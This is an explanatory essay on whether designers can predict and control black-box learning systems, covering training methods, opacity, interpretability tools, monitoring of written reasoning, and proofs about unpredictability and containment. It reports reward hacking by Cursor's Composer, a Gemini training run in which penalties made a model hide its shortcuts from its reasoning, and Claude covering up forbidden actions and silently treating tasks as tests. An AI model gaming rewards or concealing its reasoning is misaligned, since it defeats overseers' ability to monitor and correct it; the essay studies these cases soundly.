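# The unpredictability of black-box learning systems and whether designers keep control over them

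## Trained and evolved systems, and the argument over delegating to them

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training or selection rather than from rules that someone wrote down. The best-known are neural networks, which compute with many adjustable numbers called weights. Chatbots, image classifiers and much of the software in self-driving cars use them. Evolutionary algorithms produce other learned systems by repeatedly varying candidate programs or designs and keeping the ones that score best.

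The people who build or train a learned system choose the method, the data and the measure of success, but they do not write the rules that the finished system follows, and they often cannot predict what it will do. Philosophers and engineers have argued for more than two decades about what follows from this. Some conclude that nobody should hand lethal or other high-stakes decisions to such systems. Others answer that people can build safeguards around a system they do not understand, or can measure how often it fails and use that to decide whether to rely on it.

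### Written rules and trained weights

Vallor and Bekey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots*, give the example of a written rule that switches on a car's right turn signal 75 metres before a planned right turn. Anyone can read the rule to see why the signal came on, and can edit it to change the distance. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias described the programmer of such software as controlling every detail of the machine's behaviour, with every error traceable to them. Expert systems, which reason from a stored list of explicit rules (to find the fault in a motor, say), give the programmer slightly less control, because the programmer does not fix the order in which the program applies the rules. But the programmer can still read and correct each one.

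Rules for driving past a cyclist are much harder to write, because the situations are too many and too ambiguous. So designers train a network instead. They feed it inputs such as road conditions and speed, compare its steering and braking with what a good driver would do, and adjust its weights to reduce the difference.

A network with two weights is small enough to work through by hand. One input, x₁, represents how near a cyclist is, and the other, x₂, represents how wet the road is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The output is the brake pressure, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights start at arbitrary values, w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. In the first training example, the cyclist is close (x₁ = 1), the road is damp (x₂ = 0.5), and a good driver braked with a pressure of 0.8.

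- The network's output is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is 0.4 too low.
- The learning rule adds to each weight the error times that weight's input times a step size, here 0.5.
- So w₁ becomes 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and w₂ becomes 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5.
- On the same example the network now gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the error has dropped from 0.4 to 0.15.

In a second example there is no cyclist, the road is soaked, and the driver braked at only 0.1. The network gives 0.5, so the rule cuts w₂ to 0.3 and leaves w₁ alone, since its input was zero. But w₂ also contributes to the first answer, which falls back from 0.65 to 0.55. Each correction disturbs the others, and the weights settle only after many passes over the data, in this case near w₁ = 0.75 and w₂ = 0.1. Nobody chose those numbers, but with only two weights a person can still see that cyclists count for more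 than rain.

Practical networks stack many such units in layers, pass each unit's sum through another function, and may have billions of weights. They are trained in roughly the same way, by nudging each weight in the direction that reduces the error and then moving on to the next examples.

### Evolving a path through a maze

Evolutionary algorithms need a way to score attempts but no worked examples. Matthias illustrates them with a maze whose solution is a string of left and right turns. For a maze with six junctions, the correct route might be R L L R L R. After a wrong turn, the walker hits a wall, backs out and continues to the next junction. The algorithm isn't given the correct route. It starts with random strings, follows each one through the maze and counts the collisions.

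| String | Collisions |
|---|---|
| R L L L R L | 3 |
| L R L R L R | 2 |
| R R R L L L | 4 |
| L R R L L R | 4 |

The algorithm discards the bottom two and recombines the others. If it cuts both after the third turn and joins the front of one to the back of the other, one offspring is R L L R L R, which gets through without a collision. The other is L R L L R L, which collides five times and drops out in the next round. The algorithm also occasionally flips a turn at random, which is called mutation. Without mutation, a population in which every survivor began with L could never produce a string that begins with R.

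One round was enough here because the example was designed that way. The process usually takes many rounds, and Matthias notes that the solution it finds may not be the best one. A computer could try all 64 strings for six junctions, but for forty junctions there are more than a trillion.

The designer of this search still decides what the symbols mean. Matthias thinks the designer gives up even that in genetic programming, a variant in which programs themselves evolve. That claim is a little too strong, since somebody still has to supply the basic instructions and the scoring rule, although nobody writes the resulting program.

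### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning uses scores to train systems that act step by step. A number called the reward measures how well the system's actions turned out, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Matthias's example is the software that controls sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower. During a week-long conference on floor 34, idle lifts should wait on that floor, and they should stop waiting there once the conference ends.

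Suppose the software keeps an estimate of how long passengers wait for each place an idle lift might park: 40 seconds for the lobby, 60 for floor 34. It occasionally tries the option that looks worse, because otherwise it could not find out that conditions had changed. During the conference, one such trial produces a wait of 20 seconds, and the estimate for floor 34 moves a tenth of the way towards that, from 60 to 56. Seven such trials bring the estimate to about 39, below the lobby's 40, and idle lifts begin to park on floor 34. On an ordinary day, the same trial would have made somebody wait longer. Matthias concludes that any system that learns by trial and error must make errors, and that its designer has to permit them.

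The designer directly controls the reward, but a reward can encourage behaviour nobody intended. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its programming model Composer partly on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that training at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward. Later it increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. The team fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures. It discovered the second through monitoring and changed the reward.

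### Frozen systems and systems that keep learning

Developers can run reinforcement learning in a simulation, stop, and release a system whose weights never change again. Jackson and colleagues describe simulated environments as the main way of training coding models. Matthias's claim that reinforcement learning abolishes the line between training and use is therefore true of the lifts he discusses, but not in general.

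Today's AI agents usually have frozen weights, according to Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) in *Learning on the Job*. Updating the weights takes training infrastructure, can make a model lose older skills, and requires new evaluation and safety checks each time. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats the need for new checks as the main obstacle, because benchmark reports, security reviews and external sign-offs all apply to one exact set of weights and so don't cover a model that learns after release.

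Changing conditions are an argument for delegating to systems that keep learning. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The machines generate too much data for the company to store it all and retrain from scratch whenever a new configuration arrives. Methods that kept learning while preserving earlier knowledge cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent relative to the alternatives.

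Some systems fall between the two. Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, and tests each one first. For an earlier model, Cursor needed one and a half to two hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next training step. Composer is therefore closer to a rapid series of frozen systems than to Matthias's lifts, which change with no test in between.

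A system's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes memory software, gave a frozen model a store of written lessons from past episodes. On simulated banking tasks, its success rate rose to 1.6 times the baseline when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it also received corrections after failures. Each task came up four times, so part of the gain came from remembering cases it had already met. Such changes can also undo earlier gains, so a test result from before an update may not hold after it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating a language model in stages. One method, which rewrites the model's instructions, brought a large improvement on financial questions, but that improvement almost vanished once the method moved on to biology.

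Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs are fed back to it as inputs.

### Delegation and high stakes

In this section, delegation means letting a system's output take effect without a person deciding the individual case. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, use the word more broadly, for any transfer of a task along with authority and responsibility. The narrower sense fits the dispute, which is about the absence of a human decision between output and effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes recommending an action from executing it, because permission to execute can change how fast and how far the consequences spread, and it removes a chance for review beforehand.

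Whether people delegate a decision to a technology depends on how they use it. When Vallor and Bekey wrote, oncologists vetted the treatment plans that IBM's Watson proposed, so the hospitals had not delegated the choice. Matthias discusses a network that detects lung cancer in biopsy images and is meant for regions with no experienced pathologist, where the diagnosis stands unless someone else happens to question it. A language model that answers questions in a chat window only produces text, but *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that the model becomes part of a control loop once it can restart a service or change a job's configuration. A reviewer who approves every recommendation without reading it has also effectively delegated the decision. Regulators are starting to plan for cases with no reviewer. EASA (2026), the European Union's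 aviation safety agency, has published draft guidance that extends to operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

Most delegation to automated systems is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* lists outputs ranging from a restaurant recommendation to a denial of bail and "target identified and engaged". Four factors raise the stakes of a decision.

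- **Severity.** Vallor and Bekey contrast a security robot that might bruise a toddler's foot in a shopping mall with a two-ton vehicle at highway speed, or an armed robot.
- **Irreversibility.** Somebody can delete a drafted email, but not recall a sent one. The EU AI Act's *Article 7*, which sets out how the European Commission is to judge whether a use of AI is high-risk, makes reversibility one of its criteria and adds that harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.
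- **Speed.** A doctor has time to question a treatment plan. A self-driving car may have to act before any supervisor could.
- **Number of cases.** A system that errs once in 10,000 decisions and makes one decision a day will err about once in 27 years. At a million decisions a day it errs a hundred times daily.

### The argument against delegation, and two replies

Alan Turing remarked in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine is largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, and the case against delegation starts from that ignorance.

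1. A learned system is a black box: people can observe its inputs and outputs, but its inner workings do not explain its behaviour to them.
2. So its designers cannot predict its behaviour.
3. So its designers do not control it.
4. High-stakes decisions need such control.
5. So nobody should delegate high-stakes decisions to a learned system.

Matthias supplies most of the first three steps. He calls neural networks black boxes because people can find out what a network has learned only by testing it with inputs. If the network keeps learning, even this check is incomplete, because what it has learned keeps changing. Matthias does not go on to step 5, since he thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic. He concludes that they leave a "responsibility gap", harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Vallor and Bekey support step 4 by arguing that people remain accountable for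 what they deliberately design, so it would be irresponsible to let themselves lose meaningful control of it.

Each inference also relies on an unstated assumption. Step 2 follows from step 1 only if prediction requires understanding the inner workings, and step 3 follows from step 2 only if control requires prediction.

One reply is that control does not require prediction, because people can control behaviour they could not foresee by building interference mechanisms, which stop, veto, correct or limit a system while it runs. The other reply is that step 4 is false, because a known and sufficiently low failure rate can justify delegation even where people can neither predict nor control the individual decision.

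Vallor and Bekey come close to the appeal to failure rates when they write that responsible designers would release a self-learning system only if it fails markedly less often in controlled tests than the average person does at the same task. Matthias had dismissed such figures in a footnote, writing that even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their optimum, this does not rule out errors and so does not help settle who is responsible for one. But Matthias was asking whom to blame after a failure, and such a figure might still help someone decide whether to install a lift.

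## What makes a system a black box

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing wrote that a learning machine's teacher may be able to predict its behaviour to some extent, despite being ignorant of what happens inside it. He contrasted this ignorance with ordinary computing, where the programmer wants a clear picture of the machine's state at each moment and struggles to get one. The argument against delegation therefore has to explain why someone who doesn't know what happens inside a machine can't predict its behaviour even to some extent.

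The same paper gives an example of opacity in a program that did not learn. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the program's response to an untried number. The program was a black box to anyone who could see only its replies, but not to Turing, who had its instructions.

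### Opaque to whom, and about what

A system is opaque to a person, with respect to a question, if that person cannot answer the question by examining the system's inner workings with the access, skill and time they have. The same system can therefore be opaque to someone for one question but not for another. For example, an engineer who knows that a car's network receives no sound can be certain that a honk did not make the car brake, but may have no idea why it braked for a shadow.

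Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, separates three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or state keeps the system to itself, and disclosure would solve it. The second is lack of expertise, as when a defendant receives the source code of the program that scored them but cannot read code, and an expert can help. The third remains even when a skilled person has full access to the system, including its weights. Burrell's example is a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Its middle units did not correspond to the bars and loops a person would look for, so inspecting them did not show how the network told a 3 from an 8.

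If a law forced companies to publish their models' weights, the models would no longer be secret, but they would still be hard to understand. This is already true of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model whose weights anyone can download. Researchers at Anthropic have full access to the company's Claude models, yet they write in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

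The argument against delegation depends on this last kind of opacity, because it is about designers, who have access to the system and the skill to examine it. A hospital or an army that buys a system may face all three kinds at once.

### Why a list of weights is not an explanation

In the two-weight braking network, anyone could see that cyclists count for more than rain, because each weight belonged to one named input and acted on its own. That stops working as soon as the network has a middle layer. Suppose two middle units both add up the nearness of a cyclist (x₁) and the wetness of the road (x₂), and one of them responds only above a threshold:

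- h₁ = x₁ + x₂
- h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, or 0 if that is negative
- brake pressure = h₁ − 2h₂

When a cyclist comes close, the brake pressure rises from 0 to 1 on a dry road (x₂ = 0) but falls from 1 to 0 on a soaked road (x₂ = 1). The cyclist input has a weight of +1 into both units, as it would in a network that braked properly, so the dangerous behaviour comes from the combination of weights. The individual weights are also partly arbitrary, because doubling the weights into h₁ and halving the weight out of it changes the numbers but not the network's behaviour.

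With so few numbers, someone could find the fault by trying all four extreme cases. Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion weights, and its inputs are passages of text, which are far too numerous to try. An engineer with the full list of weights can calculate the output for any one input, but only by repeating the network's own calculations for each case. An explanation, such as "the car stops braking for cyclists when the road is wet", would also cover cases that nobody has run.

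### Opacity and unpredictability

It is easy to slide from "nobody understands it" to "nobody can predict it". Four examples show that these are different properties.

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | Thermostat | Double pendulum, after a few seconds |
| **Closed** | Sealed calculator | Large network on unfamiliar inputs |

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 is easy to understand and predict. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, follows equations that physics students learn. But when it swings widely, small errors in measuring its starting position grow so fast that understanding the mechanism completely does not help much in predicting its motion. If an error of a thousandth of a degree grows tenfold every second, it reaches one degree after three seconds and a hundred degrees after five.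 Measuring the starting position ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only one second.

Conversely, the owner of a sealed calculator may know nothing about its circuits and still be confident that 7 × 8 will give 56.

A large network facing inputs unlike anything in its training or testing is both closed and hard to predict, though not for the pendulum's reason. Turing pointed out that digital machines jump between clearly separate states, so tiny physical disturbances do not build up in them. If a network with frozen weights gets the same input and the same random draws, it should in principle give the same output. The trouble is that nobody has run it on the new inputs and nobody knows what rule it follows there. (Mathematics also sets limits on predicting programs, but they apply to written programs too.)

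The calculator is therefore a counterexample to the first inference in the argument against delegation, from "black box" to "unpredictable". A defender of the argument could fairly object that everyone knows what a calculator is supposed to compute and can check its answers, while nobody has an equally exact specification for telling pedestrians from shadows. But a long record of tests can partly replace a specification. People predicted aspirin's effects for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

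A record of a system's past behavior is a good guide only while new cases resemble the old ones. It loses much of its value under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in training or testing. People would then want to rely on an understanding of the system's inner workings, which they don't have for a black box. Designers therefore often cannot predict what a black box will do in conditions unlike those they have tested. How much this matters depends on how often such conditions arise and how much people can learn about the system's inner workings.

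### How far networks can be opened

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into parts that a person can understand and describing how those parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has now turned mostly to work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, and the practical need has grown. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

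Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful about the original project. Much of the pessimism came from individual units, or neurons, that seemed to do unrelated jobs, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes most such cases to design problems in older networks and to weak tools. Almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model that early researchers used as their test case, was easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90 per cent of its neurons have one main job, by Cammarata's way of counting, and that only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had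 found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing". The hypothesis would be a big advance if it held up, but knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to know what the network will do. Both middle units in the braking example have simple jobs, but the network still fails when there are cyclists in the rain.

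Another approach skips the parts and translates the network's activity into text. As a language model processes a passage, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made three copies of a model:

1. The original, with frozen weights, supplies an activation.
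2. A second copy turns that activation into a short text.
3. A third copy sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation from it.

Training rewards the two helper copies when the rebuilt activations closely match the real ones. To score the match, the researchers divide the average squared error of the rebuilt activations by the average squared distance of real activations from their mean, then subtract the result from 1. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the text keeps much of the activation's information but loses a good deal of it.

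The researchers also checked whether the text describes something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the text for the end of that line already included "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference. When the shift was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although this worked only about half the time.

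The method has already been useful in practice. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes a contest in which AI investigators tried to find a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, investigators succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the translation tool and less than 3 per cent of the time without it. That is a large improvement, but a designer who relied on the tool would still miss the problem more than four times out of five.

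The translations can also be false. One translation for the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. Anyone can spot that error by rereading the prompt, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. The training objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that a translation is true. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. The computation required is another obstacle, because the tool generates hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation it translates.

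Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool that reads out concepts from a model's middle layers with a single linear calculation per layer, though they present their results as preliminary. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems built on tools that turn a model's activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

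### Written reasoning as a window

Many language models write out their working before they answer, and reading it takes much less effort than decoding activations. Reading this working is one of the main ways to judge a system's monitorability, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) term for how well people can tell what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

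Written reasoning is itself an output of the network. It may leave out what determined the answer, and training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident of this kind at Google. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut that does not do the task) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

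Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. This was one small run, and the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Written reasoning therefore remains useful evidence, but the absence of any mention of hacking is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Google gives the result as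 an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Avoiding such penalties does not guarantee that people can see how a model reasons. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some models can also change their reasoning on request. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a test of this ability, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test did not exist yet.

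Translated activations can reveal some of what a model's written reasoning leaves out. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions such as deleting important files, Anthropic's translation tool detected signs in 16 per cent of cases that Claude was treating the task as a test, which its written reasoning never mentioned.

### The dispute over readable models

Cynthia Rudin thinks trying to explain black boxes is the wrong place to start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation added to a black box afterwards is a second model, and that it must sometimes be wrong about the first. If it were always right, people could throw away the black box and use the explanation. An explanation that matches the black box in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per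 cent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. A model that fits in one sentence was about as accurate on data from Florida. It predicts a new arrest within two years for people with more than three earlier offences, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences. With this model, a defendant can see if the court has the number of offences wrong, and anyone can object to the use of age or sex. Rudin argues more generally that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

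Rudin's claim that readable models can match the accuracy of black boxes is strongest for data that comes in meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. The usual objection is that some tasks have no readable solution of equal accuracy. A camera, for example, supplies millions of pixel values, none of which means anything on its own. Nobody has written a readable set of rules that drives through a city or writes software as well as a large network does. Rudin answers that researchers have built image classifiers that explain each decision by showing similar parts of known pictures, with little loss of accuracy. But those classifiers still use an ordinary network to measure similarity, so they remain partly opaque.

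When a black box really is more accurate than a readable model, the comparison should include the people who use the system. Suppose a black box misdiagnoses 5 patients in 100 and a readable model misdiagnoses 8. If doctors can follow the readable model's reasons and catch half of its mistakes, but none of the black box's, the readable model leaves 4 patients misdiagnosed and the black box leaves 5. If doctors delegate diagnosis entirely to the system, they catch no mistakes and the readable model loses this advantage. Readability then helps mainly before release, when designers can look for faults like the one in the braking network, and after an accident, when investigators want to know what went wrong.

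## What "unpredictable" means, and what can be proved about it

Step 2 of the argument against delegation is that designers cannot predict a learned system's behaviour. Whether this is true depends on what they are trying to predict. Suppose a club player about to play a strong chess engine bets on the engine's twelfth move, on who will win, and on how many of the engine's next thousand games as White will begin with the king's pawn.

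The bet on the twelfth move is an action-level prediction, because it is about a particular step, and the player will probably lose it. The bet on the winner is an outcome-level prediction, which is about a result but not the steps that lead to it, and a bet on the engine will almost certainly win. The bet on the openings is a statistical prediction, which is about how often the engine does something but not when. A record of the engine's past games should be enough to estimate that frequency closely.

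The people who build such engines can't predict their moves much better than the club player can. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, notes that the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not know what move it would make each turn and could predict only that it would try to win. So step 2 is true of the engine's moves but not of its results.

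### Where unpredictability comes from

Some systems are unpredictable because they are random. A language model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw. If the weights give "yes" a 70 per cent chance, nobody can be sure what the next answer will be, but about 700 of the next 1,000 will be "yes". Designers can remove this randomness by fixing the draws in advance.

Sensitivity to small changes is harder to remove. A small change in the input can switch a frozen network's output from one answer to another, even though tiny errors do not build up in it as they do in a double pendulum. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Reluplex* on a network that advises drones how to avoid collisions. For one of the five situations they chose, shifting the inputs by up to 0.05 (in the network's own units) could change the advice, but no shift of up to 0.025 could. For another, no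 shift of up to 0.1 changed the advice.

Statistical predictions also become less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. One of the networks in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, learned to recognise German road signs. It classified 96 per cent of German test signs correctly, but only 88 per cent of Belgian and 82 per cent of Chinese signs, even though its designers had removed the types of sign that Germany does not have. On Chinese signs, it made about five times as many mistakes as the German error rate would have predicted.

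The chess engine is also unpredictable because it plays better than the person predicting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whom Yampolskiy quotes, distinguishes this kind of unpredictability from that of a random number generator. Yampolskiy proposes to measure unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how far an observation moves someone's beliefs. If p is the probability they gave a hypothesis before the observation and q is the probability they give it afterwards, the surprise is the sum of q × log₂(q/p) over all hypotheses.

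A spectator who knows that a die is fair learns nothing about the die when it lands on six, so q equals p and the surprise is zero, although nobody could have predicted the six. A chess spectator might give White a 10 per cent chance of having a winning position, then raise the figure to 90 per cent after watching the engine sacrifice White's queen and working out why. The surprise is then 0.9 × log₂ 9 + 0.1 × log₂(1/9), or about 2.5 bits.

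Yampolskiy adds a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. That seems doubtful as a general rule, since a beginner's blunders can surprise a master. But people usually want skill, unlike the other sources of unpredictability. A chess engine would be useless as an adviser if its owner could foresee its every move.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy calls a system unpredictable if people cannot predict "precisely and consistently" which actions it will take, even if they know its goals. He offers a proof by contradiction that any superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than every person, is unpredictable in this sense.

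1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But by definition no person is.
5. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Steps 2 and 3 are reasonable for a person working alone. A club player who could predict the engine's move in any position, in their head and within the time limit, could play those moves and be as strong as the engine.

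They fail once the predictor has tools. If the club player has a second copy of the engine, with the same settings and random draws, the player can predict every move by running the copy first. The player can also make the same decisions, as step 2 requires, but has not become a better chess player. The definition in step 4 compares the superintelligence with people, not with people who have a copy of it. So the proof supports only the narrower conclusion that no unaided person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions.

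Turing observed that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and eraser can carry out any computation that a machine can, so in principle a person could work out a language model's output by hand. But at one multiplication a second, a single token from Qwen3-32B would take about a thousand years.

A copy also has practical limits. It needs the same inputs as the original, so designers can't use it to predict what a self-driving car will do tomorrow, because they don't have tomorrow's camera images. They can use it to find out what the car would do if a child ran out at a particular spot, which is often what they want to know. If the original keeps learning after release, as Matthias's lifts do, the copy goes out of date.

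The proof also rules out only perfect prediction. A club player can often predict that the engine will recapture a piece, and can always predict its move when only one is legal. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, and argues only that it has limits. He expects those limits to be tightest for superintelligent systems in new domains.

Most learned systems are not smarter than every person, so the proof does not apply to, for example, a network that reads biopsies about as well as a pathologist. If its designers cannot predict it, the cause is unfamiliar images or sensitivity to small changes. Where the proof does apply, it applies equally to human experts. Patients cannot foresee each decision of a surgeon who knows far more than they do, and they still agree to operations. However, they know more about surgeons' motives and training than anyone knows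 about a superintelligence's.

### Running a program to find out what it does

Yampolskiy also appeals to computational irreducibility, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea that there is no quicker way to find out what some programs will do than to run them. Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule determines each new row from the one before. For some rules, nobody has found a way to get the millionth row without computing the rows before it.

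This rules out shortcuts, but people can still run the program early or on a faster machine. It also concerns exact behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy cites, found that some irreducible automata become predictable at a coarser scale, because a simpler automaton can reproduce their large-scale patterns without the details.

### Foreseeing outcomes without actions

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that authors trying to imagine a world with superintelligent machines felt "an opaque wall across the future". The idea that a lesser intelligence cannot predict all the decisions of a greater one is now named after him. One consequence of Vinge's principle is that people who design a system smarter than themselves have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the system will do.

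Several writers think people could predict more about a future with superintelligence than Vinge suggested. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argue that people may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design. As an agent becomes more capable, an observer should become less sure of its exact actions but more sure of where they will lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, replying to Vinge, argued that a superintelligence would have the technology to make the world fit its values, so those values would largely determine what the world became. People who knew its values could then predict the result without knowing any of the steps.

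These arguments work well for Deep Blue, whose programmers wrote the goal of winning into it. They are weaker for a neural network, because they depend on how well the designers know the system's goal, and designers cannot read a goal off a network's weights. Knowing the reward used in training does not always solve this problem. Cursor's team knew Composer's reward but did not expect the model to issue invalid commands to avoid a penalty.

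Yampolskiy adds that there are many ways to reach any goal, and that most of them have bad side effects. Chess is unusual in that no legal move hurts anybody. A passenger may correctly predict that a self-driving taxi will get to the airport on time without knowing whether it will speed past a school on the way.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever, though safer AI is achievable. The proof doesn't establish that impossibility. Nobody can foresee a strong chess engine's moves, but we know they will be legal because the program generates only legal ones. Similarly, a designer who wants safety only needs to know that a system will never choose a forbidden action, not which action it will choose.

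### Why no program can check every program

No program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it would ever perform a forbidden act. This follows from the undecidability of the halting problem, proved in the 1930s.

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or will run forever. Suppose a program H always decided this correctly. Somebody could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and runs H to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about at least one program.

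The result about forbidden acts follows by reduction, which means showing that a solution to the new problem would also solve the old one. For example, the forbidden act could be opening the floodgates of a dam.

1. Suppose a checker C can always tell, for any program and input, whether the program will ever open the floodgates.
2. Take any program T and any input I.
3. Write a new program W, which first runs T on I in a simulation with no connection to the dam. If T stops, W then opens the floodgates.
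4. W opens the floodgates if T stops on I, and otherwise never does.
5. So C's answer about W is also the answer to whether T stops on I.
6. C would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input. No program can do that, so C cannot exist.

The argument does not require anyone to run W. To see how hard it could be for C to assess W, suppose T searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. C could then assess W only by settling Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to do for centuries.

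The same proof works for examples other than floodgates. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of program behavior that some programs have and others lack. It does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which anyone can check by counting.

People can often prove a particular program safe, and the theorem does not rule this out. Its proof does not depend on training, so the theorem applies equally to hand-written and learned programs. It is therefore no reason to trust a neural network less than ordinary software.

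### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to a hypothetical superintelligence in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal publication 2021). They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy has to decide whether running a given program with the state of the world as input would harm humans. Their proof that no program can decide this in general is the same as the floodgate proof, except that the forbidden act is harming humans.

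A superintelligence, however, would be one particular program, and people might be able to prove that one safe. Alfonseca and colleagues address this by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate every possible program, and that it can receive any program as input from the world. If the machine carries out whatever program it receives, including programs like W, then predicting whether it will do harm is as hard as the halting problem.

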